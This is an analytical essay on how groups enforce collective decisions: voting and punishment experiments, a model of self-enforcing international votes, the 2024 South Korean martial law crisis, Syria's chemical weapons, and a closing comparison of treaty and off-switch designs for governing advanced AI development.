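In one version, players punished individually, each giving up 5 points to deduct 15 from the target. In another, three votes deducted 60 points from the target, and all four colleagues gave up 5 each, however they had voted. In a "dictator" version, the choice of one randomly picked colleague counted for all four. Ambrus and Greiner also ran each version with errors, in which the public record wrongly showed one in ten contributions as a failure to contribute.

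| Who decides on punishment | Average contribution, out of 50 | Average earnings | Contribution with errors | Earnings with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 23.3 | 53.7 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Three of four colleagues | 36.8 | 65.2 | 27.6 | 58.0 |
| One colleague for all | 27.6 | 49.6 | 21.0 | 45.9 |

Players would earn 50 points each if nobody contributed or punished, and 75 if everyone contributed. Without errors, majority voting raised average earnings by 11.5 points compared with individual punishment. We calculate from the game's payoffs that 6.7 points of this gain came from higher contributions and 4.8 from less punishment.

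The larger fine was not enough to produce this improvement. In the dictator version, a dictator could impose the same 60 points at the same price, but groups ended up slightly worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. The vote helped because it protected contributors. When the record had no errors, majorities never punished a contributor, whereas contributors lost an average of 2.1 points per round under individual punishment. Non-contributors lost about 9 points under either rule. They voted to punish other non-contributors more often than they voted to punish contributors, so a player who breaks a rule may still help to enforce it.

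Voting helped less when the record contained errors. All the colleagues saw the same record, so they shared any mistake in it, and no voting threshold could correct that. Under majority voting, a contributor wrongly recorded as giving nothing lost about 18 points, as estimated from the average losses. This is twice the average for non-contributors, probably because these mistakes happened mostly in cooperative groups, where more people were willing to vote for punishment.

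But even 18 points is only about half of what a player gained by keeping his endowment. As in Xiao and Houser's experiment, the threat of losing money cannot by itself explain why people contributed. Players in fixed groups may also have wanted to keep the others contributing in later rounds.

According to the German science news service idw, Pfattheicher, Böhm and Kesberg (2018) found in *The Advantage of Democratic Peer Punishment in Sustaining Cooperation within Groups* that punishment reduced free-riding most when the group decided democratically whether to punish and how severely.

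### An experiment in which voting did not help

van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, expected majority voting to do better than individual punishment but found the opposite. Their 184 students in Utrecht played in groups of four, with new groups every round and the same return on contributions as in Siena. A punisher paid 2 points to take 6 from the target. Depending on the version, a punishment needed one, two or all three of the target's colleagues. Each student played ten rounds with punishment.

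In a statistical model that accounts for the 0-to-20 limit on contributions, individual punishment raised contributions by 13.9 points over the game without punishment, majority voting by 10.2 and unanimity by 5.9. However, none of the differences between the three rules was statistically significant in the most cautious version of this model. In a simpler comparison of whole sessions, only individual punishment and unanimity differed significantly from each other.

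Both voting rules protected contributors. The majority rule blocked 91% of the punishments aimed at players who had contributed at least as much as the others' average, and unanimity blocked 98%. But the rules also protected free-riders. When somebody wanted to punish a player under the majority rule, no second colleague agreed 58% of the time. Under unanimity, 81% of targets went unpunished because fewer than three colleagues wanted to punish them.

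| | Casari and Luini | Ambrus and Greiner | van Miltenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | five players, new groups each round | five players, fixed groups | four players, new groups each round |
| Rounds with punishment | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Votes needed | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3, or all 3 |
| Who pays for a punishment | those who asked for it | all four colleagues | those who asked for it |
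| Contributions under individual punishment | 22% of the endowment | 47% | higher than under either voting rule |
| Contributions under voting | 42% | 74% | lowest under unanimity |
| Earnings | 13% above the last round without punishment, compared with 20% below it under individual punishment | 65.2 with voting, 53.7 with individual punishment | no clear change from playing without punishment, all three rules taken together |

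Neither the high threshold nor playing with new people each round can explain why voting did worse in Utrecht. Ambrus and Greiner required an even larger share of the colleagues to agree, and Casari and Luini also had participants play with new people each round, yet voting helped in both experiments.

van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that contributions under their majority rule were very similar to those under Casari and Luini's two-supporter rule. The results differ because *individual* punishment worked much better in Utrecht than in Siena. They attribute this to differences between the participants, like those that Herrmann and colleagues found between societies. In Siena, antisocial punishment reduced contributions, but in Utrecht it had no detectable effect on them.

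This explanation fits the voting rules. In both Siena and Utrecht, a vote could only block punishments that players would otherwise have carried out alone, so whether it helped would depend on whether most of those punishments were harmful or justified. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, a majority could also add to a punishment by making the fourth colleague pay his share. But neither of the first two experiments compared different groups of participants under the same design, so the explanation remains untested. Antisocial punishment was also not especially rare in Utrecht, where players aimed a quarter of all punishments at those who had contributed at least the average.

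### Voting on who may be punished

A group can also vote on a rule instead of on each case. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009), in *Who to punish?*, let groups decide by majority whether members could punish low contributors, high contributors, both or nobody. In 160 group votes, no group allowed members to punish high contributors. Groups were reluctant to allow any punishment at first but gradually began to allow it for low contributors. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), reports that a minority of groups never allowed any punishment.

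Such a rule could avoid the problem in Utrecht. Once the group has agreed that members may punish low contributors, one willing member is enough to punish a free-rider, and nobody may punish a generous player. However, this requires everyone to know who contributed. On our council, members may disagree about whether A has broken the rules, so they would still need to vote on his case.

Members might also vote against having punishment. In *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation* (2019), Botelho, Harrison and colleagues had participants play both with and without sanctions, then vote on which system to keep. When participants could not build reputations with one another, none of the laboratory societies had a majority for sanctions. This makes sense if punishment lowers earnings, as individual punishment did in Siena.

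*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2006 experiment in which participants could move between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. The original tested 84 people in a single laboratory. The new study used seven European laboratories, and the results in five of them met every criterion for replication that the researchers had set in advance. In those five, most people joined groups with sanctions, where they cooperated and earned more on average than people in groups without them. The results in the other two were similar in direction but weaker. This is good evidence that sanctions can attract and help cooperative people, but it does not show that voting works better, because members sanctioned one another individually.

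### Waiting for others to join

A member who wants to punish a defector may hesitate to do it alone. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models this problem. According to ScienceBlog's *Coordinated punishment leads to increased cooperation*, people in earlier models punished without coordinating, so the losses from punishment could exceed the gains from the resulting cooperation. In the new model, members first signal that they are willing to punish, and they act only if the punishment is coordinated.

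We can see why this helps by changing the rules of our council. At present, B loses 1 by voting against A even if the motion fails, so she prefers to stay away unless each colleague is at least 36% likely to vote. Suppose instead that members first signal whether they are willing to vote against A, which lowers their payoff by 0.1. They vote only if at least three have signaled, and each voter loses 1 only if the vote takes place.

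If exactly two others signal, B's signal reduces her loss from 4 to 1, apart from the 0.1. If all three others signal, she loses 1 that she could have saved. If fewer than two signal, she loses only the 0.1. When each colleague signals with probability p, it is worth her while to join them if

3 × 3p²(1 − p) − p³ > 0.1.

This holds when p is between about 11% and close to 90%, so the tipping point has fallen from 36% to 11%. If signaling were free, there would be no tipping point, and B would gain from signaling even if she thought her colleagues were very unlikely to signal. The voting rules in Siena and Utrecht came close to this, because a failed request did not lower the player's earnings.

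Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019), in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, found that the most common preference among their participants was to punish a peer only if a third person did so too, especially among those reluctant to punish first. A second-order free-rider would instead leave the punishment to the other person. These preferences can still leave A unpunished if B, C, D and E all wait for somebody else to begin. A ballot that lets each of them say "I will if enough others will" would reveal that they agree.

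But other evidence suggests that many people punish without considering what the others do. In another part of Casari and Luini's experiment, players punished in turn and could see how much punishment each target had already received, but they mostly did not adjust their own. Casari and Luini suggest that people enjoy punishing for its own sake. Van Miltenburg and colleagues likewise found that players were no more likely to ask for a punishment when it needed several supporters. Ambrus and Greiner's players did tend to favor punishment more often when they voted than when they punished individually, but the difference was clear only for punishment of non-contributors in the version with errors.

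The experiments therefore support only part of the model. They show that coordination can protect contributors and that many people prefer it. None of them tested Boyd and colleagues' claim that coordinated punishers can spread when they are rare, because that would require letting successful types become more common over time.

### How a real council is harder

In a public-goods game, A's defection hurts all his colleagues equally (each loses 8 in the Siena version), so they all have a reason to want him to contribute. The players never face a defector who robs B and C but leaves D and E alone, the case in which our council had trouble finding a third vote. They also learn automatically what everyone contributed, so nobody has to investigate.

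The stakes are also small. A player in Siena gained about 24 euro cents by contributing nothing in a round, and one in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment gained 70 Australian cents. Experiments with these amounts can be used to study anger and fairness, but they can't show much about how members would vote if opposing a powerful colleague could end their careers. In Siena and Utrecht, players could not find out who had punished them, which protected voters from direct revenge. Players also paid nothing for an unsuccessful request. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that, in reality, people may have to commit before they know whether others will agree, and that this would make collective punishment harder.

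A computer counted the votes and collected the fines in all three experiments, so a defector could not falsify the count, refuse to pay or shut down the vote. The players also could not halt a defection, because they could punish only after everyone had decided what to contribute.

None of the three designs let players offer bribes either. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, each colleague lost 5 points when a punishment passed and gained nothing from it within the round, so in the last round two selfish colleagues would let A go without a bribe. He would need to bribe them only if they were angry at him or felt a duty to punish him, and an experiment that allowed bribes could measure how much he would have to offer.

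## Who carries out the council's decision

In our example, A loses his gain and a further 30 as soon as three colleagues vote against him. In the laboratory a computer enforced such votes, but on a real council somebody has to go to A, stop the sale and collect the fine, and A may resist.

### Votes and force

Suppose each member employs some guards, and the side with more guards wins a fight. A has five guards and each of his colleagues has one. B, C, D and E all vote to halt him, but their four guards can't stop his five, so A completes the sale and keeps his 10.

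If A has only three guards, his colleagues can stop him, but they need all four of their guards to do it. Only three votes were needed to pass the motion. If E keeps his guard at home, each side has three guards and the others can't stop A. E can therefore block the decision, although he has no veto under the voting rule. If E sends his guard to help A instead, A has four guards against three.

A council can therefore halt a defector only if the loyal members have enough votes to reach the threshold and the members willing to act are stronger than the defector and his helpers. Some members may vote to halt him but not act. In our example, a member loses 1 by voting for the motion, and B loses 4 if A escapes. If B would lose another 2 by sending her guard, she will still send it when it is needed. If she would lose another 5, she will keep it at home even though she voted to halt A.

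Often the members have no guards of their own, and one person commands all the guards. Suppose A commands 20 guards and needs at least 12 of them to hold the building while he sells the property. Nine guards can then stop him by doing nothing. Like the captains at Myerson's court, each guard wants to refuse only if he expects most of the others to refuse. A public vote can give all the guards a reason to expect this.

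### When outvoted members obey

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, asked when sovereign states would obey a vote that nobody can enforce. In their model, an organization with N members repeatedly decides whether to take a joint action, such as changing a common tariff. The action works only if every member takes part, and each member then gets a benefit B. By taking part, a supporter loses θ_L, which is less than B, and an opponent loses θ_H, which is more. Members don't know which side they will be on in future decisions.

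If somebody could enforce the result, the members would want to act whenever the supporters' total gain was at least as large as the opponents' total loss. That gives a threshold of

q* = N × (θ_H − B)/(θ_H − θ_L),

rounded up. Without an enforcer, an outvoted member saves θ_H − B by refusing to take part. In the model, cooperation then ends for good, so the condition resembles the earlier one for good standing. He obeys if

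θ_H − B ≤ U(q) × δ/(1 − δ),

where U(q) is a member's average payoff per period under a threshold of q votes.

For example, suppose a council has five members and each action gives every supporter a gain of 2 and every opponent a loss of 2. Each member is equally likely to support or oppose an action, independently of the others. If members obey, the best threshold is three votes.

| Votes needed | Average payoff per period | Discount factor at which outvoted members obey |
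|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | at least 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.25 | at least 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.06 | any |

With a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation under a threshold of three is worth about 3.4, so an outvoted member accepts a loss of 2. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth only 1.5 and he refuses. Raising the threshold to four gives him even less reason to comply, because he still saves 2 by refusing, while the council acts less often and he has less to lose. Only unanimity solves the problem, because it never requires an opponent to act, but all five members agree to act only once in 32 decisions. Maggi and Morelli proved that the best rule in their main model is always either q* or unanimity.

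Majority voting should be easier to sustain when governments are stable and the organization makes decisions often, because both raise the discount factor. High stakes make it harder. If an opponent would lose 5 from an unusually sensitive decision, future cooperation worth 3.4 wouldn't be enough to make him obey. So an organization may do best with majority voting on routine matters and unanimity on sensitive ones. The European Union does something like this by requiring unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members.

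Majority voting is easier to sustain among members who usually agree. Suppose our five members share an opinion in half of all decisions and have independent opinions in the other half. The average payoff under a threshold of three rises to 0.69, and the discount factor they need falls from 0.84 to 0.74. Compensating opponents also lowers the required discount factor. If the supporters pay each opponent 1, he loses only 1 by taking part, and a discount factor of 0.73 is enough. But the supporters must be willing to pay, and larger payments would tempt supporters to pose as opponents.

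Maggi and Morelli also found that a growing organization may switch from unanimity to majority voting, but never back. They cite the European Union and the International Standards Organization, which both moved toward majority voting. These examples fit the model, but they don't rule out simpler explanations, such as that large organizations find unanimity too slow.

A council doesn't need A's cooperation to halt him if the others are strong enough. If they aren't, A is like an outvoted member, except that he loses far more by obeying than the members in the model do, because he must give up his gain of 10 and pay 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, he prefers this to leaving only if membership is worth at least 4.4 to him in every period. If the council only asks him to give up the gain, 1.1 is enough. A council without force therefore can't impose a penalty larger than the value of staying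 in it.

Unanimity doesn't help here because it would give A a veto. If the council excludes him from the vote, it again has to make him obey a decision he opposes. Maggi and Morelli suggest as an intuition, without proof, that the best workable rule may give a veto only to members who would lose less than others if the organization broke up.

### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. A military decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. But the constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members, 151 of 300, demand it. Yoon could prevent that majority by keeping 150 members away.

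Police closed the gates, and some members, including the speaker, climbed over the fence. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building, where staff had blocked the way with furniture. At about one in the morning the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Eighteen of those votes came from President Yoon's party. The soldiers began to leave soon afterward, but Yoon did not announce the end of martial law until about half past four.

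The majority was larger than necessary, but if the soldiers had removed 40 of those members before the vote, the remaining 150 would have been one short. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had phoned him and told him to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members had gathered to vote. The commander did not carry out the order. A colonel in the command that defends the capital testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge toward the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove the members, but the Constitutional Court found that he had.

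The vote cannot explain why the soldiers held back before it took place. The court credited the Assembly's quick decision to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. The vote may explain more of what came next. It gave every officer a public legal reason to refuse further orders, and every officer knew the others had heard the result too. But crowds had also gathered outside, television was showing the events live, and the operation was already failing. A single case can't show how much each factor mattered.

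Punishing Yoon took more votes. Impeachment required two thirds of all members, or 200, and the opposition had only 192. On December 7 most of the president's party left the chamber. Only 195 members voted, so the motion failed without a count. A week later 204 voted in favor, which suspended Yoon from office. Removing him then required the votes of at least six Constitutional Court judges. The court has nine seats, but three were empty when the Assembly impeached him, so at that point a single judge could have blocked his removal. The court had eight judges when it ruled on April 4, 2025, and all eight voted to remove him.

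The arrest of South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol showed how little a decision achieves when armed people oppose it. On January 3, 2025, investigators went to his residence with a court warrant, but presidential guards and soldiers blocked them for more than five hours, and they left without him. On January 15 they returned with a much larger police force. Most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators detained him.

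In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for offenses that included obstructing his arrest. In February it convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life. He appealed both judgments. The court also imprisoned his former defense minister, who had helped carry out the plan. Officers who get a similar order in the future will have more reason to refuse than those of 2024 did, because they will know from these cases that obeying can lead to prison.

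### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and agreed to give up its arsenal, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In February 2017 the United Nations Security Council voted on sanctions. Nine of its 15 members voted in favor, which is enough to pass a resolution unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it. Russia and China both vetoed this one. Later that year Russia also vetoed an extension of the investigation that had identified who was responsible.

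The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives no member state a veto. Members can make important decisions by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and they have twice done so despite Russia's opposition. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organization.

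The lower threshold allowed the members to reach a decision, but the organization had no force to disarm Syria. Syria lost its vote there but kept whatever weapons it had hidden. The United States had force and used it without the Security Council's approval. In April 2017 it fired missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, the organization's investigators concluded in 2023, the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on the town of Douma. The United States then attacked Syria again, joined by Britain and France. The Syrian government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and its successors let inspectors search for any remaining weapons.

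After the vote in Seoul, soldiers in the building had to choose between two authorities in their own country. A Syrian pilot did not face that choice, because diplomats in The Hague could not promote him, protect him or put him on trial for obeying his commander, and he had no reason to think that their vote would influence the other pilots.

### Three designs for controlling AI

Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence try to settle in advance who can act on a decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop the development of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. MIRI expects such a system to escape human control and probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,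 2025) presents a draft treaty for this purpose. A council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Either country could also veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes instead that a group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes.

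Another design, called multi-sovereign deterrence, builds on Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who describe a situation similar to nuclear deterrence, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. This design would add an international organization that controls most of the world's most powerful AI computers. The organization could cut off a state's access to the computers, and the member states would keep their own means of shutting the computers down.

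| | Who can halt a project | Who can block a halt | Who can misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | The United States or China, by refusing permission; any member state, by sabotage or attack | The United States or China, by vetoing an inspection or a pause | A state that attacks a rival on weak evidence |
| Project described by Forethought | Any founding member, with an off-switch; any four, by refusing to unlock the AI | The United States, in any vote | A founder that threatens a shutdown to get concessions; the United States, in ordinary decisions |
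| Multi-sovereign deterrence | The organization; about 30% of the members, with an off-switch; a strong state, by attack | A state that hides its computers or can repel an attack | Any 30% of the members; the organization; a strong state |

### Halting by refusing permission

A council needs the least force when a project can't start without its consent. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would regulate *training*, the computation that gives an AI model its abilities, by the number of arithmetic operations used. Companies could freely train models with fewer than 10²² operations, while training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. Between those limits, training could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved it in writing. Either country could therefore stop such a project by withholding its inspector's signature.

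One country's objection is enough to prevent a project from starting, and may also be enough to keep it running once training has begun. If the AI shows worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but either country can veto the body's decisions.

Secret projects raise the same problem. Both countries must consent to an inspection of a suspicious site, and the suspected country must also approve the inspectors. The articles on voting and disputes don't exclude an accused country from the vote. With two members and a threshold of two, the halting guarantee fails if either is disloyal. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations, which might reveal a secret site, but neither could get the council to declare the other guilty.

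The treaty would also require countries to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored building. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given ability to a third of what it was each year. At that rate, a project that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 12 after four years, which is below the limit. The treaty would therefore ban some AI research too, but a small research group is harder to find than a large building full of chips.

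Forethought proposes a different way to withhold consent. The project would encrypt its AI models and divide the key among the nine founding members, so that at least two thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to unlock a model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, mentions Shamir's secret sharing as a possible method. In a version for two people, the secret is the number where a line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so neither person can learn anything about the number alone, but two points determine the line, so together they can find it. With nine members, each would get a point on a curve that takes six points to determine.

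The United States and the other four English-speaking founders could not unlock a model by themselves, even though they might control most of the votes. The threshold is enforced mathematically, so it doesn't depend on police. But the computers have to unlock a model before they can run it, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy it. Half of the computing power would be on American territory.

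### Who may use the off-switch

The founders therefore also need a way to stop a model that is already running. Forethought treats enforcement as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. With only 48% of the votes, the other members could not use this rule to stop the United States. So the plan gives the leaders of every founding country access to off-switches for the data centers, the buildings that house the computers.

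If each founder can use the switches alone, the threshold for halting is one out of nine. One loyal founder can halt a defector even if the other eight are disloyal, but one disloyal founder can also halt honest work. A founder could threaten a shutdown whenever it wanted a larger share of the profits. A short interruption might do little harm, unless a rival outside the project was close behind.

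MacAskill concedes in Forethought's newsletter that the United States might not accept the switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That version would remove most of the other countries' power to halt the United States. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their investments, the United States would keep 78% of them even if all the others destroyed theirs. MacAskill has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

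Under multi-sovereign deterrence, more than one country would have to agree to use the collective off-switch. The suggested threshold is about 30% of members, although it could be higher. In an organization of ten states, any three could halt a project. They could therefore stop a defector even if the other seven were disloyal, but three plotters could also halt honest work. With 100 members, 30 would have to agree, which would make abuse by a small group much harder. If votes were weighted by population or computing power, one or two large states might reach the threshold by themselves.

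All these switches depend on a connection that the host country doesn't control. A government that sends soldiers into a data center may have time to disconnect the switch or replace the parts that respond to it. The other states can still vote, but they can't enforce the result, just as B, C, D and E can't when A has five guards.

### Acting without a vote

Both multi-sovereign deterrence and the MIRI treaty therefore allow states to use force on their own. Under the treaty, any member state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The state should normally try sanctions and other peaceful means first. It would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the danger was over, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterward, but since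 it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably veto a finding against itself.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance of former rivals against an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why the treaty relies so much on its members' force. But this alliance may have to attack one of its own rather than the usual outside enemy.

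A country that acts alone avoids the veto that protected Syria, but it needs strength as well as evidence. New Zealand could not bomb an American data center, and the United States could retaliate against any country that did. Multi-sovereign deterrence is meant to limit the damage by placing data centers far from cities and by requiring trade restrictions and sabotage before missiles. Its defenders point out that Ukraine has attacked targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so this is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react to a first strike in peacetime.

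A government could also use the danger of AI as an excuse to weaken a rival. The treaty forbids states to use an attack to gain territory or overthrow a government, but the same states would have to enforce this ban. Critics add that governments could turn the treaty's monitoring against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think an uncontrolled race is more dangerous, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control over the most powerful technology ever built.

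States may still prefer to break these agreements. In Maggi and Morelli's model, an outvoted member obeys because it fears losing future cooperation. A state that expects superintelligence to make it stronger than all the others together has no such fear, since nobody could punish it afterward. If its leaders instead believe that the first superintelligence would kill everyone, they see nothing to gain from breaking the ban and need little policing. Scher and colleagues rely on governments coming to believe this, and they acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.
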